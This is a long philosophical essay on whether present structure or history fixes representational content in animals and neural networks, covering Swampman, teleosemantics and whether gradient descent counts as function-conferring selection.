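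Williams argues that correspondences are too easy to find to fix content. Suppose that activity along the time dimension is 0.2 for the Battle of Hastings, 0.5 for Columbus's first voyage and 0.9 for the storming of the Bastille. These values are in the same order as the dates. If you pair the lowest value with the cheapest house and so on, they are also in the same order as the prices of any three houses, but nobody would say that the model represents the houses.

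The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. Researchers can measure whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar, for instance whether both give cat and dog a high similarity score and cat and car a low one. Some have argued that networks become more alike in this way as they get larger because they all approximate the structure of one reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* replies that this likeness does not show what the networks' states represent. It also describes a 2026 analysis in which much of the reported likeness disappeared once the researchers corrected for chance matches, which are more common in larger networks.

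Williams therefore requires that the system use the correspondence in a way that explains its success. First, the relations among its states have to affect its processing. Neurons may differ slightly in color in a way that happens to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Some language models appear to respond to relations among their states. Researchers extracted the change that a model makes when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added this change to a state that would have produced "China", the model could produce "Beijing" instead. The method was far from perfect and had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

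Second, success has to depend on how good the correspondence is. This excludes accidental matches, such as one between a frog's brain and some distant asteroids, because the asteroids do not affect how well the frog does. But it also means the correspondence cannot fix content until something determines what counts as success.

Williams imagines that Poland has officially moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that learned the old capital still completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. The model's weights, its output and the facts about Poland are the same either way, so none of them determines which task it is performing.

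Williams suggests that training history could supply the missing standard, because pre-training and later training on human judgments reward different things, but does not claim that it is the only candidate. Another researcher, Jacqueline Harding, simply stipulates the task. A present-structure theorist could also appeal to what the model's users want. For example, a tourist who asks for the capital of Poland wants a true answer.

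How researchers should read their results depends on which standard of success they use. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues altered the activations of two models so that they matched a city's real location less well, and the models then made more mistakes about which country the city was in. Williams objects that these models had only been through pre-training, so their success should depend on whether they predicted likely text, not on whether their answers were true. Williams proposes separately strengthening the match with real geography and the match with word statistics to see which helps more. The results could differ depending on what the researchers counted as help. So structural correspondence does not give the present-structure view a standard of its own, though a theorist who already has one may be able to use the correspondence to decide which states to credit for success.

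### Content from the best interpretation

A theorist could also start with the whole system and ask which interpretation makes the best sense of it. In 1974 the American philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis's interpreter could therefore use facts about the inside of Karl's head as well as his behavior, whereas Davidson's had only behavior to go on. This approach allows for mistakes, since an interpretation on which Karl is right about most things and wrong about a few may fit better than one that gives every odd remark a special meaning.

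Chalmers adapts this project to AI. The interpreter is given the computational facts about a system and the relevant facts about its environment, and has to work out what the system believes and aims at. But Chalmers counts a network's history among the computational facts, and allows that the correlations that matter may be those that existed during training. The project is therefore compatible with the view that history helps fix content and with the view that it doesn't. It is a present-structure theory only if history is just evidence for the other facts, so that the interpreter no longer needs it once those facts are known.

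Chalmers's later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behavior makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that this matches the interpretivist definition of belief, except that Chalmers stipulates it rather than offering it as a theory of what beliefs are. By this definition, two systems that behave alike in every situation have the same quasi-beliefs, whatever their histories. A historical theorist can accept this, because stipulating a term does not settle what gives ordinary beliefs their content.

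In the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski's version of teleosemantics, the meaning of a thing is what it has been optimized to reflect. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski (2025) distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically-optimized if some process in its past, such as evolution or training, optimized it. It is structurally-optimized if assuming that it is optimized for something predicts its features well, however it came about. For example, you can predict many of a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that they serve to win the game, without knowing how the grandmaster learned to play.

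James Diacoumis, whose comments prompted the post, objected that the structural version only describes things as if something had optimized them, and so is no longer teleosemantics. Demski grants that this is probably right about the history of the term, but thinks the structural version keeps the important idea. He considers the choice between the two versions largely open and thinks each has a drawback.

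A drawback of the structural version is that it implies accidental patterns can have meaning. Suppose that drifting dust keeps forming rows of five symbols, each equally likely to be any of 20. The chance that a given row reads "1+1=2" is 1 in 20⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million, so a billion rows would contain it about 300 times. The assumption of optimization predicts the dust as a whole badly, because the dust is random, but it works very well for any one of those 300 rows, and Demski argues that we have to be able to consider things individually. If structural optimization is enough for meaning, then each of those rows means that one plus one is two. The historical version avoids this result because nothing ever optimized the dust.

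A present-structure theorist can also avoid attributing meaning to the row of dust. In reply to Demski, Diacoumis suggests that a state has content only if one mechanism produces it and another uses it, and that this depends on how the mechanisms work now, not on whether any process selected them. Nothing uses the row of dust, so it has no content of its own, and a person who reads it supplies the meaning. The same reasoning applies on any theory that requires a state to have a role, so the example counts only against theories on which anything has meaning if a meaningful reading fits it.

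The example becomes harder if, by an even greater coincidence, the dust forms a working calculator. Pressing the keys for 1 + 1 makes the display show 2, and other sums also come out right. Most present-structure theorists would say that its states represent numbers. Now suppose that it gives the right answer to every sum except 1 + 1, for which it shows 3. They can call this an error, since the simplest description of the device is that it adds and has one fault. But if every answer is too high by one, it is just as simple to say that the device correctly computes the sum plus one as to say that it adds incorrectly. Nothing about its present structure makes its answers mistakes, whereas if a factory had built the same device to add, every answer would be wrong.

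The present-structure view can therefore account for occasional errors, which depart from a pattern, but it has trouble with systematic ones. Suppose a language model activated R whenever a comment described a list as sorted, and never checked the list. Its behavior would fit the hypothesis that R represents what the comment says. A historical theorist could still say that R represents the order of the list and is often wrong, provided that training kept R because it matched the order. A present-structure theorist could say this only by appealing to something outside the network, such as the users' need for programs that work.

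Lalor defends a position between the two. Lalor argues that a structure has content only if there is a causal explanation of why it still exists, of a kind that gives it a function, but that a structure that arose by chance can meet this condition almost at once. If someone found the dust calculator and kept it because it added correctly, that would soon explain why it was still there. If a fault later raised every answer by one, those answers would be errors, even if the calculator had been useful for only a few minutes.

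## Does the Swampman case refute history-based theories?

A calculator made of dust can seem to add before anyone has kept it for adding. Swampman presents the same difficulty in the case of a whole person, and many philosophers treat it as a counterexample to every historical theory of content. Their argument has five steps:

1. Swampman is physically identical to a normal person, but no process of selection, learning or design produced any of its states.
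2. On a historical theory, no state can have content without a past of that kind.
3. So on a historical theory, none of Swampman's states has content.
4. Some of Swampman's states do have content.
5. So historical theories are false.

Davidson accepted the third step for his own theory and denied the fourth. Most people find the fourth hard to deny, though their confidence depends on the thought. The critic needs only one example of a state with content. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, imagines a swamp duplicate of himself. It has never had contact with his wife or Nelson's Column, so perhaps it cannot think about them. But it is standing in water, and it would seem odd to deny that it can represent the water as wet and the bank as a better place to sit.

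### The comparison with water

Several teleosemanticists answered the objection in a 1996 symposium. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan relied on real kinds, groups whose members are alike for a good reason, so that what scientists learn about some members tends to hold for the rest. Human beings are alike because they share a history. Swampman is like them by coincidence, so it is not a human being, and for the same reason its states do not belong to the kind *representation*. Neander argued similarly that a theory of content should fit the creatures that exist, and that we should then accept whatever the best such theory implies about Swampman.

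The usual comparison is with water. People pick out water by its look and taste, and chemists discovered that it is H2O. Imagining a different liquid that looks and tastes the same does not refute that discovery. If teleosemantics is a discovery about representation and not a definition of the word, imagining Swampman should not refute it either.

Papineau once gave this reply too, and thought that a good theory could overrule intuitions about Swampman. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), he says that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed his mind by asking whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau could answer that swamp people might be conscious even without beliefs, but most people think that pigs are conscious and still eat them, on the grounds that pigs do not make plans or form relationships. Without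 beliefs and desires, swamp people could not do these things either.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had made a similar point with a medical example. A patient needs a silicon implant to restore some lost beliefs. A perfect replica of the implant forms by chance in the laboratory, and the surgeon uses it by mistake. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the replica had no history of selection.

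Papineau replies that in such cases we care about the role that beliefs play in a person's life, not what fills it. Someone dying of thirst would happily drink from an oasis of the lookalike liquid, but this is no evidence against the claim that water is H2O. On this account, teleosemantics claims only that selected states fill the role of belief in the actual world. It can allow that unselected states would fill the role in a world with swamp people, and even that those states would be beliefs, if that is how we use the word. Papineau therefore rejects the second step of the argument.

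Teleosemanticists can escape the objection easily, perhaps too easily, by allowing that Swampman might have beliefs. Kim, in a reply to Papineau, argues that if one property explains what another is, nothing can have the second without the first. If being H2O is what makes something water, there could not be water that was not H2O. Likewise, if a history of selection is what makes a state a belief, there could not be a belief without one. A teleosemanticist who allows that Swampman might have beliefs therefore seems to be saying only that beliefs happen to have such histories, and someone who thinks that present structure fixes content could agree. Kim concludes that teleosemanticists need to confront the intuition about Swampman directly.

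### What holds a kind together

Papineau once left the question open, but by 2022 he held that Swampman definitely would not represent anything. He argues this in reply to the philosopher Peter Schulte.

Schulte argues that the reduction of water to H2O is a good one because water's chemical composition explains the features by which people recognize it. It isn't enough that two things always go together. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 percent of the earth, but that isn't what it is to be water. Schulte argues that a history of selection does not explain the features by which people recognize representation, which concern how states respond to the world and guide behavior now. Swampman has all those features without the history, so something else must explain them.

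Papineau answers by distinguishing the question of why a particular sample or animal has certain features from the question of why those features keep turning up together in many samples or animals. Only the answer to the second, he argues, explains what holds a kind together. For water, the molecules explain both, which makes the two questions easy to confuse. But all copies of *Moby Dick* begin with the same words because printers copied them from one original, not because the copies share a physical ingredient. Similarly, tigers share many features because they descend from the same ancestors.

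A third sort of kind depends on selection. Swallows, some bats and dragonflies all catch insects in flight. They have sharp senses, can swoop, and have large beaks or mouths, but they did not inherit these features from a common insect-catching ancestor. Similar pressures produced the features separately in each group. Papineau thinks representation is a kind of this sort. He lists five features that representational systems share:

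- They use internal states to fit behavior to conditions outside.
- They usually have a range of states for a range of conditions, as a frog has for prey in different directions.
- They can detect the same thing from varied evidence, as a monkey recognizes a leopard from different angles or when a branch hides part of it.
- They build complex representations out of simpler ones, such as representations of edges.
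- They adjust their responses through learning.

Sophisticated eyes alone evolved separately dozens of times. It would be an astonishing coincidence if all these systems had the same five features for no common reason. According to Papineau, they share the features because selection favored animals that could fit their behavior to their circumstances, and to represent is to have been selected for doing this. Swampman has the features, but not because of selection, so it does not belong to the same kind.

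This is a good answer to Schulte, because it shows that a history can unify a kind even when it does not explain how any one member works. It is less clear that the history decides membership. Suppose that lightning produced a bird exactly like a swallow, which then lived on insects that it caught in the air. Papineau says that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it, so he would have to say that this bird is not one. Most people would probably say that it is one with an unusual origin. The verdict about tigers is easier to accept, since "tiger" names a species, but Papineau himself groups representation with aerial insectivores.

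Papineau concedes that histories of selection may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, and that theorists can do productive work without them. So his argument protects the claim that representation is a historical kind, but it leaves room for objections from critics who want a theory of content to show how representations explain what creatures do.

### Swampman as an experiment on explanations

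In *What really lives in the swamp?*, Richmond (2023) agrees with Millikan that nobody can learn what representation is by declaring Swampman an example of it. But he thinks the case is better used to test whether scientific explanations depend on history.

Richmond compares the Swampman case with one from physics. A student hears that quantum mechanics refers to observers and concludes that it depends on conscious minds. A teacher might ask the student to imagine a universe without minds in which a physics laboratory forms by chance and runs a standard experiment. The usual explanation of the result would still work there, so the explanation does not depend on consciousness. The teacher does not have to show that the laboratory belongs to any kind. Biologists reason in the same way when they show a toad a piece of cardboard to find out which features of prey the toad responds to. The fact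 that cardboard is not really prey is no objection to the experiment.

If Davidson went to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and the scientists weren't told which was which, both teams could study how their subject remembers things or finds its way around using their ordinary methods, including talk of representations. Their models should predict behavior equally well and be equally useful to a doctor. Richmond infers that explanations of this sort do not rely on a history of selection. If a scientific kind should have only the features that its role in explanation requires, then a history of selection is not part of what representation is.

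The reply about real kinds doesn't affect this argument, and neither does the fact that Swampman is imaginary. But the argument faces a risk familiar from experiments on brain damage, where a patient may still perform a task because another part of the brain has taken over. Something else might likewise have taken over the role of history in the second laboratory. Richmond sees no plausible candidate, but the scientists' knowledge of what human eyes and memories are normally like may be one. They can use it to decide which of Swampman's responses count as mistakes, and it comes from creatures with histories. If lightning produced an animal unlike any other, the scientists could still map its brain and predict its movements, but they might not be able to say whether it snapped at a pellet by mistake or because it liked pellets.

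Richmond's test strongly supports the claim that history isn't needed to explain how a system produces its behavior. It gives weaker support for the claim that history isn't needed to distinguish success from error, which is the problem that led people to historical theories. A critic could respond that scientists rarely check an animal's evolutionary history before scoring its errors, and that Swampman's ordinary interest in staying alive would determine what counts as an error in many cases.

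### Explaining the intuition away

Another way to defend a historical theory is to deny that Swampman's states have content and explain why they seem to. Dretske did this by imagining that a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota. The needle on the duplicate's gas gauge moves as the tank empties, but Dretske expected people to agree that it doesn't represent the level of gas, since nothing gave it the function of doing so. They should then say the same about Swampman's states. Many people don't see Swampman as being like a gauge, though, and the argument doesn't work for them.

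Ryder's 2010 conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* offers a fuller explanation. It starts with a hypothesis Ryder calls SINBAD, which holds that the cerebral cortex is a machine for building models of regularities in the world. Ryder compares the cortex to a device that takes in a hat, makes a mold of it, shrinks the mold and casts a small plastic hat. The plastic hat represents the shape of the original because the original served as its template and the device is for copying shapes. If the device broke down and produced a lump that looked like Elvis, the lump would not represent Elvis. All of Swampman's brain cells are like that lump. They had no templates, so none of them represents anything, even those that resemble Davidson's cells for his mother or for red.

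Ryder then explains why we are tempted to think otherwise. A hiker might find a rock that happens to have the same shape as Davidson's house and use it to work out where the back door is. The rock does not represent the house, but it is accurate enough to be useful. Swampman's brain contains a structure that matches the house just as well, and Swampman uses it to get around. An observer can therefore assign the structure a "pragmatic" content and say that Swampman expects to find the kitchen on the left. Swampman even has something like beliefs and desires. For Ryder, beliefs differ from desires in how the brain uses them, and Swampman's brain uses its states in the same ways as Davidson's.

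Nothing determines which things Swampman's states are supposed to match. If Davidson mistakes an elm for a beech, the template of his beech-state makes this an error, but if one of Swampman's states fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing makes it a state about beeches. Ryder goes further and says that, apart from the fact that Swampman happens to be in our world, it might as well have a very inaccurate model of some bizarre world as an accurate model of ours.

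This reply makes the fourth step easier to deny, because it leaves Swampman with almost everything that people wanted to give it. But if pragmatic content is enough to explain why Swampman opens the right door, it seems enough to explain why Davidson does, and a critic will ask what the other sort of content adds. Ryder can answer that only Davidson's history explains how his brain came to match his house, and that only Davidson can be determinately wrong. The critic can accept the first point, since it explains only how the match arose. The second depends on how many errors a present-structure theory can account for without history. Ryder acknowledges that his case also depends on whether the cortex works roughly as SINBAD describes.

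### Content that arrives soon after the lightning

A historical theorist can also say that Swampman lacks content only at first. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content, but holds that its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings, gets feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This follows from his broad account of functions, on which learning or a contribution to survival can establish functions, as natural selection does for a species. If Swampman reaches for a branch, pulls itself out of the water and tends to do the same next time, its states have begun to acquire the kind of history that content requires.

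Lalor argues that a duplicate's states could acquire content within a single act. He imagines a duplicate that appears just as the original is about to shoo a fly away. A moment later, both start to move a hand. The duplicate will soon stop unless there is a fly near it too, in which case its eyes follow the fly and what it sees keeps the hand moving. The states that guide the hand now persist because they track the fly, and Lalor concludes that they are about the fly from that moment. Some brain states could come to represent edges in the same way, within a few eye movements. Millikan and Neander would call this a mere replica of learning, but Lalor thinks it is dogmatic to insist that only evolution can get learning started.

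Lalor considers a more generous version, on which Swampman gets all its contents at once as soon as something ties it to a particular planet. He rejects this because Swampman would then have thoughts about Pat Buchanan, the American politician, without ever having heard of him. On his view, each content has to come from contact with the thing itself, or with people or books that can lead to it. Swampman can want to climb a beech as soon as it starts to get feedback from its search for one, perhaps by asking a passerby. If something moved it from planet to planet too quickly for it to finish looking at anything, its states would have no content.

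Lalor's account makes the disagreement with the critics very brief, perhaps by stretching the idea of a causal reason for a state's persistence. When selection keeps a kind of heart in a population, animals with worse hearts leave fewer descendants. In the first second of the encounter with the fly, by contrast, nothing has yet competed with the state or threatened to remove it, and it might well have persisted without any success. Shea's version takes longer but is easier to defend, because later behavior depends on what worked.

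Both versions leave the first moment unexplained. Someone who is sure that Swampman represents the water as wet will be just as sure before it has moved. Richmond suggests sending Swampman to the laboratory sooner. He adds that if a few seconds of feedback can provide everything explanations need, it is hard to say what millions of years of evolution contributed. Shea can reply that evolution and learning are alternative ways of stabilizing the same thing, so neither is needed in every case, but a theorist who requires both has more trouble answering the objection.

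### Versions without a miracle

The comparison with water works only if Swampman is imaginary. Papineau acknowledges that actual swamp people would be a real threat to teleosemantics. Chemists could dismiss a few odd molecules to keep their theory simple, but if many actual creatures had states that played the role of belief without any history of selection, teleosemantics would be false.

Uwe Peters argues that many real creatures have been in Swampman's position, because every type of representation must have had a first owner. The first animal with a shadow detector would be one example, since historical theories deny content to its state but not to the same state in its descendants.

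Because of these cases, historical theorists can't say that nothing actual resembles Swampman. But the cases are much less damaging than a population of swamp people would be. Each first owner may have had millions of descendants, so selection still explains nearly all the actual cases, and a theorist can treat the first owners as exceptions. The intuition is also weaker, because few people have firm views about whether the first shadow detector represented anything, whereas it is hard to deny that a being who talks about wet feet has thoughts. It is still uncomfortable that, on a historical theory, the child's state has content and the parent's does not, even though both respond to shadows in exactly the same way. Historical theorists already accept this about functions, since on their view the first heart was not yet for pumping.

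Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes a case closer to Swampman. A computer generates random zeros and ones and turns each pair into one of the four chemical letters of DNA. A machine builds the resulting molecule, and a technician puts it into a cell that can grow into an organism. Nearly all the results would die at once, but one could be a human-like baby, whom Sebastián calls Randoman. He would grow up, go to school and perhaps get a PhD. If the technician had copied Davidson's DNA instead, a historical theorist could say that the child inherited Davidson's history. The theorist can't say this about Randoman, because his genes are not copies of anyone's. The cell he grew from did have an evolutionary history, but Sebastián replies that selection never favored such cells for carrying information about the world.

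Randoman is possible under the laws of nature, but that doesn't mean he exists. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so the chance of producing a particular one at random is 1 in a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Many other genomes would also produce human-like people, but nobody should expect to meet a person produced this way. Sebastián argues that this improbability is irrelevant, because the possible future inhabitants of our world should guide our theories too. But Papineau's 2001 reply was about what actually fills the role of belief, and a creature that never exists has no states to fill that role.

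Randoman also has a childhood. He learns what strawberries look like by seeing and eating them, so theorists who allow learning to give states functions can say that he has thoughts about strawberries. Sebastián says he is arguing only against those who think that some of our mental contents require evolution. But he doubts that learning can supply every content a person has. If he is right, theorists who rely on learning still have to explain the remaining contents, especially those of basic perception.

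Sebastián's second argument is stronger, and it doesn't need Randoman to exist. Suppose Randoman goes into a shop because he mistakes raspberries for strawberries. If scientists can fully explain such behavior without mentioning content, they can explain ours without it too, and content has no explanatory role. If they need content, Randoman has states with content even though he has no ancestors. A defender of the comparison with water could say that Randoman has only a lookalike of representation, which Sebastián calls representation*. But we have everything Randoman has, plus the history, so we have representation* too. If representation* explains his behavior, it also explains ours, and the history adds nothing to the explanation.

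The comparison with water has no counterpart to this, because water does not contain the lookalike liquid along with its H2O, so chemists never have to ask which of the two explains how water behaves. Papineau can still say that only the history explains why representational systems across the animal kingdom are so alike. The two sides now want different things from a theory of content. Swampman is not a counterexample if the theory is meant to say what unites a natural kind. But if it is meant to explain the behavior of one creature, Swampman and Randoman are good evidence that evolution is not essential, though they leave open whether the creature needs some shorter history for its states to count as mistaken.

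### Swamp cases that engineers could build

In AI, a duplicate without the usual history can be made in practice. A network with 20 weights, each either −1 or 1, has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings, and a program could quickly write all of them to a disk. If training would have led to one of these settings, the disk would then hold an identical network that nobody trained. An engineer could repeat this procedure, which doesn't depend on an improbable accident like the one that creates Swampman.

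A small network whose weights were set by chance lacks the relevant history only until someone tests it. Once an engineer tries all the settings and keeps the one that works, the search has selected that network for what it does. And a network with 20 weights does so little that few people would insist its states are about anything. Nobody could produce a large language model this way, because there are far too many possible settings, so a language model made by chance is as imaginary as Swampman. Engineers more often produce systems with unusual histories than systems with none. They copy a trained network's weights into a new file, which resembles copying Davidson's DNA, or they write a small network's weights by hand, in which case a designer's purpose takes the place of training.

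These possibilities make the comparison with water less secure for AI than for animals. On Papineau's 2001 account, the comparison works only while actual exceptions are rare, and for small networks their rarity depends on what engineers choose to build. Shea's answer to Swampman may also fail to apply to networks. Swampman learns from what happens to it, but most networks run on fixed weights, so a network made by chance could answer questions for years without being changed by its successes or failures. It would acquire a relevant history only if something outside it responded to its successes, such as users who kept it because its answers were good.

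Ordinary trained models raise a different difficulty. *The Concept of Representation in ML* observes that a theory basing content solely on evolutionary history will struggle to account for language models, because they did not evolve. Papineau's argument about kinds does not settle how to classify them. Language models appear to have some of his five features, such as a range of states for a range of conditions, but they did not get them from natural selection on animals. They might therefore fall outside the kind, as Swampman does, or the kind might be broader than Papineau's examples suggest, with training as another cause of the same features. The answer depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection.

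## Is gradient descent a selection process that gives functions?

Biologists often summarize natural selection in three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Gradient descent seems to meet none of these conditions. A training run usually has a single set of weights, without rivals or offspring. The computer also works out which way to move each weight before changing it, rather than making random changes for the environment to test.

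According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theorists usually trace functions to natural selection or "some other similar process", which leaves open how similar the process must be. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein call training "a form of artificial selection", in which weight configurations that reduce error are more likely to be retained. A gradient step does not quite fit this description, because it changes the current weights slightly, however good they are, unless the loss is flat at that point.

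### Three ways to change a weight

The differences are easiest to see with one weight, w, and the loss (w − 2)²/2, which is smallest when w is 2. If w starts at 0, the slope of the loss is −2, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.2 and lowers the loss from 2 to 1.62. The computer calculates 0.2 without trying any alternatives, and before any network with that weight has done anything.

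An engineer could instead make two copies of the network, set w to −0.5 in one and 0.5 in the other, and test both. Their losses are 3.125 and 1.125. Deleting the copy with the higher loss is selection, though on a very small scale, because the surviving network has the weight 0.5 as a result of its lower loss.

Reward learning is harder to classify. Suppose a model chooses between outputs A and B, and only A earns a reward. A single number represents the model's preference: the log-odds of A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. It starts at 0, so the model picks at random, with a probability of 0.50 for each output. If it picks A, a common learning rule raises the log-odds by the learning rate times the reward times 1 minus A's probability. With a rate and a reward of 1, the log-odds rise to 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 0.62. If the model picks A again,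 the probability rises to 0.71. If it picks B, it gets no reward and the log-odds stay the same.

Reward learning looks much more like an animal that tries an action, gets food and repeats the action. Yet its learning rule also follows a gradient, so the use of gradients can't by itself rule out selection. Pre-training could even make the same change, because if the next word in the training text is A, a step on the usual loss also moves the log-odds from 0 to 0.5. But in pre-training the text supplied A, and the model need not have produced it. In reward learning, the model produced A, and the good result made A more likely. Selected-effects functions depend on what an item itself did, so this difference matters even when the arithmetic is the same.

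Testing variants can give the slope that gradient descent uses, so someone might reply that gradient descent is selection by a shortcut. The losses of the engineer's two copies differ by 2 and their weights by 1, which gives exactly the slope that the gradient step used. For more complicated losses, testing nearby variants gives approximately the slope. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) treats evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent on random batches of data as equivalent in a limit. But two procedures can reach the same weights by the same path and still have different kinds of history, and a historical theorist can't ignore that difference. The engineer's rejected copy existed and failed a test, whereas the variants implicitly compared in computing a gradient never existed.

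### Functions without copying

The philosopher Justin Garson loosens the requirements for a function in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016). On this theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some items last longer than others, even if none of them make copies.

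Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, illustrate this with a rat in a new place, where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and each connects through a synapse to a third neuron that makes the rat feed. The rat gets food when it tries a red thing but not when it tries a blue one, so its brain keeps the first synapse and eliminates the second. The surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding, because the brain kept it for doing that. Its activity can therefore represent something edible or, on Neander's theory, something red.

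The philosopher Justine Kingsbury objects that selection requires things that reproduce and form a lineage, whereas a hypothesis you accept merely outlasts the one you discard. Garson and Papineau answer that this requirement is arbitrary. They argue that people accept selected-effects theories because these distinguish functions from lucky accidents, explain why a trait is there and allow for malfunction. Differential retention, in which some things are kept and others discarded, also does all of this. It covers learning by trial and error too, as when a baby finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one. Millikan treats each repetition of a learned behavior as a copy of earlier ones, but Garson finds it more natural to say that one disposition outlasts the others.

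But Garson does not count every useful change in the brain as selection. By Hebb's rule, when one neuron often activates another, the two become more likely to be active together in future. This can happen without any other connection losing out, and Garson denies that it creates a new function by itself. His theory also requires connections to compete, as they seem to have done in experiments on kittens in the 1960s. If a kitten could not see with one eye from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. If it could not see with either eye, the neurons kept their ability to respond to both. Disuse alone therefore does not explain the loss in the first case, and the researchers inferred that connections from the working eye had driven out those from the other eye.

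The gradient step from 0 to 0.2 resembles Hebb's rule more than the competition in the kitten's brain, because the weight changed without displacing anything. In reward learning, the probabilities of A and B sum to 1, so when A rises to 0.62, B falls to 0.38. Outputs also compete for probability during pre-training, but there A's probability rises because of what someone else wrote, not because of any effect A had.

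### What counts as a population

Garson's theory needs the phrase "within a population" to avoid giving functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away sooner than hard ones, so hardness helps explain why the remaining rocks have lasted. But a rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned. Garson's first answer was that members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas rocks scattered on a beach don't.

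Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson replied that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbors. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, a ratio of 0.4, whereas paradigm populations have much higher ratios. Brandon Conley objected by imagining the rocks in a machine that shakes them until they all collide. Peter Schulte proposed that the members of a population must compete, meaning that one harms another's chances by doing what improves its own. The rocks don't meet this condition, because a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one.

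These exchanges led to a revised definition, which Garson (2024) gives in *Functions and Populations*. On this definition, a population is a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it. They may compete for the resource or help each other get it. Rocks don't use anything up, so they are not a population.

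Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, had already argued that the appeal to interactions is arbitrary. Two strains of bacteria can grow at different rates in a flask with plenty of food, and biologists call this natural selection even though neither strain affects the other. Bourrat would treat functions as a matter of degree and let rocks have very weak ones, because sorting without multiplication cannot build anything as complex as an eye. Even this view does not cover the simple gradient step, since sorting also needs more than one item.

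Another problem is where a population ends. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, points out that two competing neurons also compete with other structures in the brain, and indirectly with the neurons of rival animals. Garson's revised definition helps exclude structures of other types, but it does less to exclude the neurons of two animals that want the same food, because those neurons are of the same type and depend on a common resource. Garson accepts some vagueness here, as with any ordinary word, but a theorist needs to know which rivals an item outlasted before saying what it was selected for.

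In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) defines cumulative selection without requiring a population or reproduction. It occurs when a system's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the recent ones. An example is a single lock with 23 wheels of letters. If someone spins all the wheels once a second, the right phrase should take about 10²⁵ years to appear, but only about ten minutes if each correct letter stays in place while the other wheels spin.

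Arthur includes neural networks among the examples, and training on small batches introduces some randomness. Suppose one training example has the loss (w − 1)²/2 and another has (w − 3)²/2, so their average is smallest at 2. Each step uses one of them, picked at random, and the learning rate is again 0.1. At 0, both examples push the weight upward, and it moves by 0.5 in about three steps. At 2, they push in opposite directions, so moving that far takes at least seven steps and usually many more. The weight therefore spends most of its time near 2.

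This fits Arthur's description only partly. The random choice of examples makes the weight jitter, but the slope takes it to 2 and would do so without the randomness. A weight can also stay where it is because the loss is flat there, even if the loss is high. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature that makes a state last longer, so a network stuck on a high plateau would count as adapted. A theory of function needs a closer connection between lasting and performing well.

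A selection process that gives functions also needs more than a state that keeps itself in place. When an electric current stops a man from letting go of a pole, his grip keeps itself in place because it keeps the current flowing through him. A weight that returns to 2 whenever something nudges it away also keeps itself in place, but it has outlasted alternatives only if training also produced some.

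### Competition inside a network

Selection might take place among parts of a single network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as a large stock of variation and gradient descent as a strongly directed kind of selection, which strengthens patterns of weights that reduce the error and weakens others. On this account, selection acts on circuits, which are groups of weights that work together, rather than on whole networks.

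A small calculation shows how circuits can compete. Let the output be 3a + b, where a and b are the strengths of two circuits and the correct output is 6. The loss is half the square of the error, and both strengths start at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes a to 1.8 and b to 0.6. The output is now 5.4 + 0.6 = 6, so the error is zero and both circuits stop growing. Without the first circuit, the second would have kept growing toward 6. The error is in effect a limited resource, because both circuits need it to grow and each reduces it as it grows.

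This nearly meets Garson's revised definition of a population. It is a weaker case than the rat's synapses, because training did not eliminate the second circuit. Neither circuit had contributed anything before the first step, so no past effect explains that step. Past effects could matter later in a long training run, when training keeps an established circuit strong because it continues to reduce the error on new examples.

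Identifying the circuits is harder. In a large network, the same weight may belong to many circuits, which makes it difficult to count the circuits that competed or say which were eliminated. Someone who thinks that pre-training gave a state a function should be able to point to an alternative the network might have used, and show that the state prevailed because of what it did. A fall in the loss isn't enough to show this, though researchers might be able to show it for a few small networks.

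### Choosing among checkpoints and training runs

Developers also use a more familiar kind of selection. They save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and may train several versions with different settings. Then they test the candidates and keep the best. These candidates actually exist, and they compete to be the released model.

Suppose a company releases a candidate model that passes 90 out of 100 programming tests instead of one that passes 70. Does this choice give a function to R, the state that leads a model to write a binary search? If only the first candidate has R, and R accounts for its better score, then the released model has R partly because of what R did. If both candidates have R, the choice does not explain why the released model has it.

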